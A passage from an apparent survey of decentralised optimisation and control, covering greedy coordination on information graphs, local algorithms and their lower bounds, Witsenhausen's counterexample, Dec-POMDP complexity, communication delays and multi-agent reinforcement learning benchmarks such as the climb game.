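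Gharesifard and Smith's earlier bound uses only the size $\omega$ of the largest clique, and guarantees $1/(n-\omega+2)$. For ten agents in two separate groups of five, it gives one seventh, while the clique argument gives one third. Removing a link from a complete graph lowers the guarantee from one half to one third, as their bound suggests, unless the link joins the last two agents. Removing that link does not lower the worst-case guarantee, because no later agent is affected if those two duplicate each other.

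### Where to put a limited number of links

Grimsman and colleagues also worked out the best graph for a given number of links. With one exception, it consists of groups of equal or nearly equal size, with every agent linked to everyone in its own group and to no one outside it. The exception is the complete graph without its last link. The guarantees for ten agents are as follows.

| Links | Best arrangement | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
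|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody sees anybody | 0.100 |
| 5 | Five pairs | 0.167 |
| 12 | Groups of four, three and three | 0.250 |
| 20 | Two groups of five | 0.333 |
| 44 | Everyone, without the last link | 0.500 |

A designer with 20 links gains nothing from adding more until there are 44. The guarantee depends on the number of groups, not their size, so it is also one third for two groups of 500 agents, but they need 249,500 links.

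An extra link between agents can reduce the total value they collect. Suppose agent 1 can only take a resource T, worth 1. Agent 2 can take T or a resource worth 0.1, and agent 3 can take T or a resource worth 0.9. Agent 3 sees only agent 2. If agent 2 sees nobody, it takes T, so agent 3 avoids T and the total is 1.9. If agent 2 sees agent 1, it takes the resource worth 0.1 instead. Agent 3 then cannot tell that T is taken, so it takes T as well, and the total falls to 1.1. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) report in the survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* that an added link can even lower the worst-case guarantee.

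The guarantee also depends on what agents transmit. The survey describes a scheme in which agents pass on only the element that adds the most value, which can improve the guarantee when communication is limited. Agents can also communicate for more steps. In Ye and Sundaram (2020), *Distributed Maximization of Submodular and Approximately Submodular Functions*, agents on a connected network exchange messages with their neighbours to jointly choose a limited number of elements. Their guarantee approaches $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, minus an error that depends on the number of communication steps.

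The graph also helps predict performance outside the worst case. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents, each placing one of three random discs on a square, under 100 random information graphs. The area covered had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an upper limit on performance that a computer can quickly calculate from the graph alone.

### Robot teams with limited bandwidth

The graph guarantees allow for the possibility that any two agents might do the same work. Robots with cameras can duplicate each other's work only if they can look at the same ground. The inequality behind the clique argument also works with overlap in place of links. The amounts that the agents really add, each to all the choices before it, sum to exactly $V(X)$. Let $U$ be the amount by which the agents overestimate their contributions in total, because of choices they cannot see. Then

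$$V(O) \le 2V(X) + U.$$

If robots outside radio range of each other cannot see the same ground, $U$ is zero and the guarantee is still one half, however few links each robot has. If the unseen overlap is 20 percent of the value achieved, the guarantee falls to $1/2.2$, or about 45 percent.

A survey by Dutta and colleagues covers Resource-Aware distributed Greedy, a method that Xu and Tzoumas introduced in 2022 for robot teams with strict limits on computation, memory and bandwidth. The method's guarantee includes a penalty for what robots don't know about non-neighbours. In 2024, Xu and Tzoumas let the robots choose their communication links together with their actions. As of June 2026, the survey lists two gaps in the theory. Fast randomised versions of greedy choice, which examine only a sample of the options, still have no distributed counterpart that works without gathering every option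 in one place. Distributed guarantees also don't yet cover many problems in which an added choice can reduce welfare.

### Rules that look only r steps away

Deciding in a fixed order is slow, since the last agent in a clique of 500 has to wait for 499 others. In a large network, designers would prefer all agents to decide at once, each using what it can learn nearby. A rule with radius $r$ lets an agent use only information from within $r$ links of it. Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer (2010) point out in *Local Computation* that this is the same as allowing $r$ rounds of unlimited messages between neighbours, because information travels one link per round.

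One of their test problems is vertex cover, which means choosing as few nodes as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. For example, a city might post guards at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a guard at one end or both. The problem isn't local, even though each agent can check its own links. The following network, the simplest in the family they use, shows why.

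| Set | Number of agents | Neighbours of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in C1 and 100 in C2 |
| C1 | 10,000 | 100 in C0 and 1 in C3 |
| C2 | 10,000 | 10,000 in C0 |
| C3 | 100 | 100 in C1 |

Choosing all of C1 and C2 covers every link with 20,000 agents. But every agent in C0 and C1 has 101 neighbours, so an agent that sees only one step away cannot tell which of the two sets it is in. If the agents' names are random, agents in both sets must join the cover with the same probability $p$. At least one end of every link between C0 and C1 has to join, so $2p$ is at least 1. On average, at least 505,000 agents join, which is at least 25 times as many as necessary. The argument already allows for random choices, so they cannot lower this number.

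With a radius of two, agents in C0 could recognise themselves by their neighbours' 10,000 links. Kuhn and colleagues therefore add further sets, so that C0 and C1 look identical out to any chosen radius. These networks are much larger, so the limit weakens as $r$ grows. For every $r$, there is a network in which any rule costs at least on the order of

$$\frac{n^{c/r^2}}{r}$$

times the optimum, where $n$ is the number of agents and $c$ a positive constant. To stay within a fixed multiple of the optimum, the radius must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / \log\log n}$. That quantity rises by only about 40 percent between a thousand agents and a billion. A fixed radius is never enough for all networks, but the radius needed may be small compared with the network.

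Kuhn and colleagues give a similar limit in terms of $\Delta$, the largest number of neighbours, which requires a radius of order $\log\Delta/\log\log\Delta$. Later algorithms achieved this for vertex cover and for matching, in which agents form as many pairs of neighbours as possible. Davies-Peck (2026), in *Distributed Approximate Maximum Matching and Minimum Vertex Cover via Generalized Graph Decomposition*, showed that agents with very many neighbours can do better. His algorithms come close to a factor of 2 in about $\log n/(\log\log n)^2$ rounds. The agents first form clusters, and each cluster makes some decisions together. Each decision takes longer because members have to report to a centre, but each agent has far fewer separate decision-makers around it.

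Even a task that is trivial for a central planner can require distant information. Suppose each agent must become a leader or a follower, with no two leaders adjacent and every follower next to a leader. A planner can go through the agents one at a time and make each a leader unless a neighbour already is. In 1986 Luby, and separately Alon, Babai and Itai, found randomised rules that let $n$ agents do this in about $\log n$ rounds of communication between neighbours. Khoury and Schild (2026), in *No Truly Sublogarithmic-Round Algorithm for Distributed MIS in the LOCAL Model*, proved that no rule can succeed reliably on all networks in fewer than about $\log n/\log\log n$ rounds.

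The proof uses a hard network built from a sparse one in which each agent has about $\log n$ neighbours and there are no short loops. Every agent is replaced with a large clique, and half of the possible pairs between neighbouring cliques are linked at random. A clique can have only one leader. One round of the 1986 rules settles roughly one of the cliques next to any given clique, so the process takes about as many rounds as a clique has neighbouring cliques. The proof shows that cleverer rules cannot be much faster. It does not apply to vertex cover or matching, which might need fewer rounds.

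### Sharing resources with local knowledge

In 1993 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis asked how well agents can solve a linear programme if each knows only the constraints that affect it, as Bartal, Byers and Raz recount in *Fast, distributed approximation algorithms for positive linear programming*. Each agent $v$ chooses an activity level $x_v$, which uses $a_{iv}x_v$ of resource $i$. Every resource has a capacity of 1, and the agents try to maximise their total activity.

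Floréen, Kaski and colleagues (2007), in *Approximating max-min linear programs with local algorithms*, describe Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's "safe" rule. An agent assumes that all users of a resource will claim an equal share, and takes the largest amount that fits within its share of every resource it uses:

$$x_v = \min_i \frac{1}{a_{iv}\, n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of agents that use resource $i$. The rule never exceeds a capacity. If no resource has more than $m$ users, it achieves at least $1/m$ of the optimum, because no agent could do more than $m$ times as much even with its resources to itself.

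The loss can be almost that large. Suppose nine agents each use all of 100 resources, and each resource also has one other agent that uses nothing else. Every resource then has ten users, so under the safe rule all agents choose 0.1 and the total is 10.9. In the optimum, the nine choose 0 and the other 100 agents choose 1 each, for a total of 100.

Looking further helps if the aim is a high total. Floréen and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kuhn and co-authors that gets as close to the optimum as desired with a fixed radius, provided that every $a_{iv}$ is 0 or 1 and that the number of agents sharing a resource and the number of resources an agent uses are both limited. Without such limits, the radius may have to grow. *Global optimization using local information* describes an algorithm that reaches any desired accuracy in a number of rounds that grows as a power of $\log n$.

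It is harder for agents to be fair, that is, to maximise the benefit of the worst-off of several groups. The safe rule still guarantees $1/m$ of the optimum, but Floréen and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule with a fixed radius can guarantee much more than twice that. With at most ten agents per resource and three per group, the safe rule guarantees a tenth of the optimum, and no deterministic fixed-radius rule can guarantee more than $1/5.25$, or about 19 percent. Their proof uses two networks that look the same to certain agents within the radius but require different choices from them.

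### When distant influence dies out

The local lower bounds depend on abrupt choices and on agents that cannot tell their situations apart. Problems with smooth costs can be much easier. Suppose towns along a very long road must each meet a demand for power. Producing $p$ units costs a town $p^2$, and sending $q$ units to the next town costs $q^2/2$. If one town's demand rises by 1, the cheapest response is for that town to produce 1/3 more, its two neighbours 1/6 more each, and the next two 1/12 more each. The increase keeps halving with every step, so ten steps away it is about 0.0003. A town can therefore plan almost perfectly from the demands of nearby towns.

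Brown, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *On Local Computation for Optimization in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a general version. The agents minimise a sum of individual costs $f_i(x_i)$ subject to shared linear constraints $Ax = b$. Each agent collects the data of all agents within $r$ steps, ignores every constraint that involves anyone further away, solves the smaller problem and uses only its own part of the solution. Its error is then at most

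$$|x_i^{(r)} - x_i^*| \le C\lambda^r, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}.$$

Here $C$ does not depend on $r$, and $\kappa$ is the largest condition number of the matrix $A\,(\nabla^2 f)^{-1}A^\top$. The condition number is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and it measures how unevenly the problem responds to changes in different directions. The result requires that the constraints are not redundant and that the costs are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

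For the road, $\kappa$ is 9 and $\lambda$ is 1/2, the exact rate at which the effect dies out. The table shows how many steps it takes for the bound to shrink by a factor of 1,000.

| Condition number $\kappa$ | $\lambda$ | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.818 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 0.980 | 346 |

The number of agents does not appear in $\lambda$, so for a fixed $C$ and $\lambda$ the same radius works for a thousand towns or a million. The messages grow with each round, because each round passes on the data of a larger neighbourhood, and agents have to reveal their costs and constraints. Brown and colleagues advise against the method when the required radius approaches the size of the network, since every agent then collects and solves nearly the whole problem. The separately computed plans may also violate the constraints slightly, so a power network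 would need some reserve to cover the difference.

The effect of a change in demand fades more slowly with distance when sending power costs less. If it costs a fiftieth as much as before, the effect falls by only about 10 percent per step, and a town needs information from up to 70 steps away instead of 10 for the same reduction. If sending power is free, all towns share every change equally, and each needs to know the total demand.

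Distant agents can also matter less because their effects take time to arrive. Suppose agents act repeatedly, an effect spreads by one link per round, and each round's reward counts 10 percent less than the previous round's. An agent $d$ links away then cannot affect the first $d$ rounds, so it can change at most a share $0.9^d$ of the largest possible total reward. This share is 35 percent at ten links and 0.5 percent at fifty.

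With discrete choices, influence may not decay with distance. Suppose agents on a line each choose one of two radio channels and want to differ from their neighbours. If the first agent has to switch, every agent after it has to switch too, so even an agent a thousand steps away needs that information. The agents can still come close to the optimum with local information if they accept a few clashes. If groups of ten each alternate channels among themselves, clashes occur only where two groups meet, so at most about a tenth of neighbouring pairs clash.

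## Acting over time on private observations

The agents in the previous section could exchange messages before choosing, but many agents have to act before they have told one another what they saw. Their actions can also change what the others see next. Team decision theory studies such agents when they share a goal. If they agree on the best possible rules in advance, any remaining gap between them and a centralised controller comes from the information structure.

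### Teams that act once

Suppose two power stations have to meet an unexpected change in demand, $x$, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Station $i$ sees only its own measurement $y_i = x + v_i$, where the error $v_i$ also has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. It then changes its output by $u_i$. The stations want to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - u_1 - u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\right],$$

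which counts both the unmet demand and the effort of each station.

If station 2 follows the rule $u_2 = a y_2$, station 1 does best to produce half of the demand that it expects station 2 to leave unmet. Given $y_1$, it expects a demand of $y_1/2$, and it also expects station 2's measurement to be $y_1/2$. Its best reply is therefore

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} y_1 - \tfrac{a}{2} y_1\right) = \tfrac{1-a}{4}\, y_1.$$

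The two rules are best replies to each other if $a = 1/5$, which gives an expected cost of 0.6. A controller with access to both measurements would reduce it to 0.556. With no action, the expected cost would be 1.

Neither station can improve its rule alone, so by Radner's result from the first section, no other pair of rules, however complicated, can do better than 0.6 with this information. Linear rules are always optimal in a one-shot team with quadratic costs and normally distributed (Gaussian) noise. With normal distributions, the best guess of one quantity from another is linear, so the best reply to linear rules is also linear.

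Ho and Chu found that linear rules remain optimal when agents act over time and affect what others observe, provided that any agent whose observation depends on an earlier agent's action also knows everything the earlier agent knew. The later agent can then work out what the earlier agent did and subtract the effect of that action from its own observation, which turns the problem back into a one-shot team problem.

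### Witsenhausen's problem

Witsenhausen's example of 1968 breaks this condition with only two agents and two moves. The starting state $X_0$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agent 1 sees it exactly and moves it by $U_1$. Agent 2 sees the new state through noise $V$ of variance 1 and tries to cancel it:

$$X_1 = X_0 + U_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + V, \qquad X_2 = X_1 - U_2.$$

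The agents want to minimise

$$k^2\, \mathbb{E}[U_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[X_2^2].$$

Agent 1 has perfect information but is penalised for every move, while Agent 2 can move without penalty but has poor observations and doesn't know $X_0$. In the standard case, $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$.

The second term of the cost is agent 2's squared error in guessing $X_1$. Agent 1 can therefore move the state to a value that agent 2 will recognise instead of bringing it close to zero, so its action is a signal as well as a correction.

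Linear rules make poor signals. If agent 1 removes a share $a$ of the state, the best that agent 2 can do gives a total cost of

$$a^2 + \frac{25(1-a)^2}{25(1-a)^2 + 1}$$

in the standard case. This is 0.9615 if agent 1 does nothing and 1 if it cancels the state completely. In between the cost is mostly higher, for example 1.11 at $a = 1/2$, because agent 1 pays for a large move and the state is still too spread out for agent 2 to guess well. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, show that the best linear rules cost exactly 0.96. There are two of them, which remove about 4 percent and about 96 percent of the state.

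Agent 1 could instead move the state to $+4$ if it is positive and to $-4$ if it is negative. These moves cost 0.363 on average. Agent 2 only has to guess the sign, and it guesses wrong about three times in 100,000, which adds 0.002. The total of 0.365 is less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

More landing points make the moves shorter. Suppose agent 1 moves the state to the nearest of a long row of points 6.8 apart. The average squared move is $6.8^2/12$, or 3.85, which gives a cost of 0.154. Agent 2 rounds what it sees to the nearest point. It picks the wrong one only if the noise exceeds 3.4 in size, which happens about once in 1,500 times, and these mistakes add 0.031 to the average cost. The total is 0.185. Closer points would lower the cost of the moves but make mistakes more frequent.

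Researchers have improved such staircases for decades by adjusting the steps and tilting them slightly. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list most of the results in this table and add one of their own.

| What agent 1 does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Two landing points, at $\pm 5$ (Witsenhausen) | 0.404 |
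| Four landing points | 0.190 |
| Five sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| Seven sloped steps | 0.1671 |
| Ten sloped steps (Mehmetoglu and colleagues) | 0.16692 |
| Nothing, if agent 2 also knows $X_0$ | 0 |

In the eight-step rule from *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012), agent 1's moves contribute about 0.135 to the cost and agent 2's errors contribute 0.032, roughly the same division as in the simple staircase. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) credits the lowest cost to a 2017 search algorithm, but the best known figure is still about 0.167.

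The best linear rules are also an equilibrium, because each agent's best reply to a linear rule is linear. Two agents that improve their rules in turn could therefore stop at a cost of 0.96, almost six times the best known cost. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) express the requirement that neither agent can improve alone as two integral equations, which they solve numerically. The best linear pair also meets this requirement, so meeting it does not guarantee that a pair of rules is optimal.

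The disadvantage of linear rules is larger when the penalty on moves is small and the starting state varies widely. If $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 100$, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.9999. A staircase rule with points 10 apart has a cost of about 0.0009, less than a thousandth as much.

Zhu and Başar also studied longer chains, in which each later agent sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left. A middle agent has to read a signal and pass it on with the same move. With three agents and the standard values, the best linear rules they found had a cost of 0.901, compared with 0.9615 if the first two agents do nothing. This gain exists only in a narrow range of starting conditions. They proved that, for any number of agents, the best linear cost approaches the cost of leaving everything to the last agent as the starting variance grows.

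### The boundary between simple and complicated rules

For some values of $k$ and $\sigma$, linear rules are optimal even though the information condition fails. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, worked out exactly when. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at least

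$$(2 - q)\sqrt{1 - q^2},$$

where $q$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

$$\sigma^2 q\,(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1.$$

At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, almost ten times the standard $k$ of 0.2. The threshold never exceeds 2, so linear rules are always optimal if a move by agent 1 is penalised at least four times as heavily as an equally large error by agent 2.

Lu and Li proved that, below the threshold, no optimal rule for agent 1 can be written as a formula with finitely many pieces, each built from polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. This explains why the search for a closed-form solution failed for more than fifty years. The proof doesn't limit how close a simple rule can come to the optimal cost, and staircase rules already seem to come very close.

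### Many rounds: the Dec-POMDP

Computer scientists usually model longer problems with finitely many states, actions and observations. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a single agent controls a system it sees only in part. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the version with several agents, the decentralised POMDP or Dec-POMDP. In each round, every agent chooses an action, the joint action and the current state determine the probability of each next state, and the team receives one common reward. Each agent then gets a private observation. The team's plan gives each agent a rule for choosing its next action from its own past observations and actions, and the best plan maximises the expected total reward.

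A single controller can condense everything it has seen into a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state, and update it after each observation. Agents with private observations can't plan this way, because each agent also has to predict what the others will do. Their actions depend on what they have seen and on what they expect that agent to do.

The cases differ in how much computation it takes to find the best plan. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis established this for the two cases with one controller in 1987, and Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein did so for the decentralised case in 2002. These results apply when the number of rounds is at most the number of states.

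| Who decides | What they see | Finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The full state | Polynomial time |
| One controller | Partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Private observations | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

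The limits on fast planners in earlier sections depend on P differing from NP. The limit on the decentralised problem here does not, because the problem is among the hardest in NEXP, which provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If P equals NP, exponential time is enough for the decentralised problem, but polynomial time still is not. Zinovi Rabinovich, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2003 that, in the worst case, finding a plan guaranteed to come close to the best one is just as hard.

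Bernstein and co-authors also proved that the problem remains as hard for two agents whose observations together reveal the state exactly. If the agents could share those observations freely, they would face the same problem as a single controller that sees the full state, and could find the best plan in polynomial time.

### Two agents and a tiger

In a small test problem that Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, two agents stand in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each round, each agent listens or opens a door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. After any door opens, the tiger moves to a random side and the agents start again.

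| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

With two rounds, both agents should listen in the first. If they could then share what they heard, they would agree on the tiger's side 74.5 percent of the time. When they agreed, they would be right with probability 0.97 and would open the other door together, for an expected reward of 17.9. If they disagreed, they would listen again.

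If the agents can't share what they hear, each knows only the noise it heard itself. If each then opens the door its noise favours, they open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the expected reward of the second round is −12.2. Listening again is better, with a reward of −2, so the best two-round plan without communication is to listen in both rounds.

| Rounds | Best total, private observations | Best total, shared observations | Joint plans without sharing |
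|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 9 |
| 2 | −4 | 10.82 | 729 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.02 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 4.80 | 22.70 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 7.03 | 26.81 | $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

In the best silent plan for three rounds, each agent listens twice and opens a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times. With four rounds, each agent opens a door only after hearing the tiger on the same side three times. This plan yields less reward than the three-round plan, because the agents must act in every round and an extra round of listening reduces the reward by 2. With five rounds, they listen four times and open a door if at least three of the four noises came from the same side.

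Silent agents have to wait until each can be fairly sure where the tiger is and that the other has reached the same conclusion. Agents that share their observations can often act after a single round, which leaves time to start on the next tiger. Over four and five rounds, the agents that share earn about four times as much as the silent ones.

The last column counts every possible pair of rules. A rule must specify an action for each sequence of noises an agent might have heard, and the number of sequences doubles with every round. Agents that share what they hear need to track only how many more noises came from one side than from the other.

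### What communication recovers

The shared column of the table shows the agents' reward when communication is free and instant. This closes only part of the gap to a controller that sees the tiger. Such a controller would open the right door every time and earn 100 in five rounds.

If sending messages reduces the reward, agents can often manage with very few. In the game with three rounds, agents that share everything still do best to listen twice before they act, so they lose nothing by exchanging all their observations once, just before the last round. That exchange raises the total reward from 5.19 to 13.02, so it is worthwhile if sending the messages reduces the reward by no more than 7.8.

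A one-way message also recovers much of the gain from full sharing. With two rounds, agent 1 can tell agent 2 which side it heard, and both can then open the opposite door, ignoring agent 2's own observation. They always open the same door and are right 85 percent of the time, so the total is 7.5, compared with −4 without messages and 10.82 with full sharing. Most of the value of communication in this game therefore comes from coordinating the agents' actions, and less comes from the additional evidence.

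Letting agents choose to send messages at a penalty doesn't make planning easier in the worst case. If the penalty is so high that no agent ever sends one, the problem is the same as planning without communication, which is NEXP-complete.

Messages are worth less when they arrive late. Suppose each agent learns what the other heard one round late. In the game with two rounds, this information arrives too late to matter. With three rounds, both agents know in the last round what they both heard in the first, and the best plan is to open a door if those two noises agreed. Each agent ignores its more recent noise, because acting on it would risk a mismatch between their actions. The total is 8.82, a little under halfway between the totals with no communication and with free communication.

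In linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the problem remains tractable when agents share their observations with a one-step delay. Telsang and colleagues report that researchers have applied the theory of one-shot teams to this case, but that longer delays remain a challenge. Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand found a counterexample that rules out the obvious extension to longer delays.

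### Pooling evidence over a network

Delay leaves a permanent gap even among agents that tell their neighbours everything and whose actions don't affect what the others see. Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues proved this in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) for agents that collect evidence on a question with a finite number of possible answers, such as whether a machine is faulty.

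In their model, each agent makes a new observation every round. The observations are independent across agents and rounds, and together the agents eventually have enough information to identify the correct answer. The network connects every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and messages travel one link per round. The proof also requires the strength of the evidence in one observation to have a smooth enough distribution with thin tails, as it does for Gaussian data.

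Let $d_{jk}$ be the number of rounds by which agent $j$'s observations reach agent $k$ late. It is 0 for direct neighbours, 1 for their neighbours and so on. No decision rule can use observations that have not arrived, so after $t$ rounds agent $k$ can know at most the first $t - d_{jk}$ observations of each agent $j$. Carpentiero and colleagues compared the best possible decision from this evidence with that of a controller that has all observations. With two possible answers, the ratio of the two error probabilities approaches

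$$\mathcal{L}_k = \exp\left(-\sum_j d_{jk}\, \Lambda_j(s)\right), \qquad \Lambda_j(s) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{s\lambda_j}\right].$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the logarithm of how much more likely one observation by agent $j$ is under the true answer than under the false one. The number $s$, between −1 and 0, minimises the sum of all the $\Lambda_j(s)$. At that value, $\Lambda_j(s)$ is negative for every agent whose observations carry any information, so the ratio is above 1 if at least one such agent is not a direct neighbour.

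Each observation multiplies the error probability by about $e^{\Lambda_j(s)}$ in the long run. An agent that lacks a fixed number of observations therefore has an error probability that is a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the controller's. Both probabilities fall to zero at the same exponential rate.

In one example, 25 agents form a ring, and each receives messages from only one neighbour. The observations are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of either 0 or about 0.32, so a single observation reduces the error probability by only about 1.2 percent. The farthest agent's observations arrive 23 rounds late. Counting the delays from all the other agents, each agent always lacks the latest $1 + 2 + \dots + 23 = 276$ observations, so its error probability approaches about 31 times the controller's. After 40 rounds, the controller is wrong about three times in 10 million and an agent about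 once in 100,000.

The same loss can be expressed as a learning delay. If all agents are equally well informed, the delay is the average of the $d_{jk}$, which is $276/25$, or about 11 rounds, in the ring. An agent does not catch up by waiting 11 more rounds, because the controller keeps collecting evidence.

The gap depends heavily on the shape of the network. If messages in the ring could travel both ways, the delay would be about 5 rounds and the error probability about 5 times the controller's. In a one-way ring of 1,000 agents, the delay is about 500 rounds, but it is under 3 if the agents are instead linked at random, with an average of 7 or 8 neighbours each. In another example with 50 agents, only five of whom could tell all the possible answers apart, an agent lost less when those five were its direct neighbours.

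Agents can reach the limit if each one forwards a labelled summary of every observation it makes or receives. This takes more memory and communication than the usual method, in which each agent keeps a single belief and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours'. Averaging counts some evidence several times and gives recent observations uneven weight. Carpentiero and colleagues proved that averaging has a larger loss for Gaussian observations. In the one-way ring of 25, if each agent gives equal weight to its own belief and its neighbour's, the formula for averaging gives a delay of 184 rounds instead of 11.

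The permanent gap is specific to decisions that are either right or wrong. If the agents in the ring were estimating a quantity, such as the mean of their observations, the 276 missing observations would matter less over time. After 1,000 rounds, an agent would have 24,724 of the 25,000 observations, and its mean squared error would be only about 1 percent higher than the controller's. The probability of a wrong decision, however, falls exponentially with the number of observations, so missing 276 of them still multiplies it by about 31.

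## The gap measured in learned policies

Computing the best local rules for agents that act over time is intractable in general, so engineers usually let the agents learn them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into its next action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. The optimality gap is the percentage by which the learned policies perform worse than the best centralised policy.

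Let $C$ be the cost of the learned policies, $C^*$ the cost of the best centralised policy, and $C_{\text{loc}}$ the cost of the best rules that the agents' own information allows. Then

$$C - C^* = (C_{\text{loc}} - C^*) + (C - C_{\text{loc}}).$$

Training cannot remove the information loss, $C_{\text{loc}} - C^*$, but better learning could remove the training loss, $C - C_{\text{loc}}$. In the three-round tiger game, the best totals were 13.02 with shared observations and 5.19 without, so a pair of learned policies that earned 4 would lose 7.83 to missing information and 1.19 to training.

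In larger problems, nobody can compute $C_{\text{loc}}$. An experiment can still tell the losses apart if its agents have all the information they need, or if it varies what they know and keeps the training the same.

### Three ways to train a team

| Set-up | What an agent's action may depend on | What training may use |
|---|---|---|
| Train and act centrally | Everything the team has observed | Everything the team has observed |
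| Train centrally, act locally | The agent's own observations | Everything the team has observed, or the full state |
| Train and act locally | The agent's own observations | The agent's own observations and rewards |

A single learner that chooses the joint action soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. With three actions per agent, it has to score 81 joint actions for four agents and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Twenty agents that each score their own actions need only 60 scores in total.

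Central training with local action is a compromise between centralised and decentralised control. Engineers often train agents in a simulator with access to the full state, then deploy them without it. Many such methods use a critic, a second network that estimates the reward still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. Because the agents need the critic only during training, it can use information that they will lack once deployed.

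Some methods fall between the set-ups. In DCMAC, one of the methods that Bhustali and colleagues tested, each agent's action depends on everything the team has observed, but the agents choose separately. Since no agent lacks information that the others have, DCMAC's results show the effect of choosing separately.

### Value factorisation and the climb game

Value factorisation is another way to train centrally and act locally. Each agent has a network that scores its possible actions from its own observations. During training, a mixing function combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's future reward, and all the networks are adjusted to bring that estimate closer to the rewards that follow. When acting, each agent picks its highest-scoring action without using the mixing function.

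This works only if the individually best actions together form the best joint action. Value decomposition networks (VDN) ensure this by adding up the scores:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done, and $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are the team's joint history and joint action. QMIX allows any mixing function that never falls when one agent's score rises. In both methods, the agents' separate choices maximise the estimate $Q$. The estimate itself may be wrong, because many reward functions do not have either form.

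In the climb game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same reward.

| | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B | Agent 1 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the agents try all nine combinations equally often, action A earns each agent an average of −6.3, because the penalty of −30 outweighs the reward of 11 when both choose A. The closest additive fit gives A with A a value of −9.2 and C with C a value of 8.8, so both agents choose C and earn 5 instead of 11.

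A monotonic mixing function has a similar problem. It requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the other does, but agent 1's best action is A when agent 2 plays A, B when agent 2 plays B, and C when agent 2 plays C.

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms on 25 rounds of this game, in which the best total is 275. VDN reached at most 150, with agent 1 playing C and agent 2 playing B. Agent 1 could have raised the reward per round from 6 to 7 by switching to B, but VDN's estimate for that outcome was −7.67. QMIX found the optimum only in outlier runs. Even the best run gave the same estimate, −9.54, to five joint actions with true rewards between −30 and 7.

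In the climb game, the methods that learned one joint policy consistently earned 275, while DCMAC consistently earned 175, or 7 a round. An agent that learns separately has little reason to choose A until it expects the other agent to choose A about 65 percent of the time (if the other splits its remaining choices evenly). The agents have nothing to observe, so the information loss is zero and the whole shortfall is training loss.

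### Maintaining a system with spare components

The main experiment by Bhustali and colleagues measures the gap in a more realistic task. A system has four components, each with its own agent, which can inspect the component, repair it or do nothing in every period. Components go from undamaged to damaged to failed at random, and inspections identify the first two states correctly only 80 to 90 percent of the time. Repairs cost 30 to 90, inspections cost 3 to 8, and sending anyone out costs another 4. The penalty for system failure is 750 multiplied by the probability of failure.

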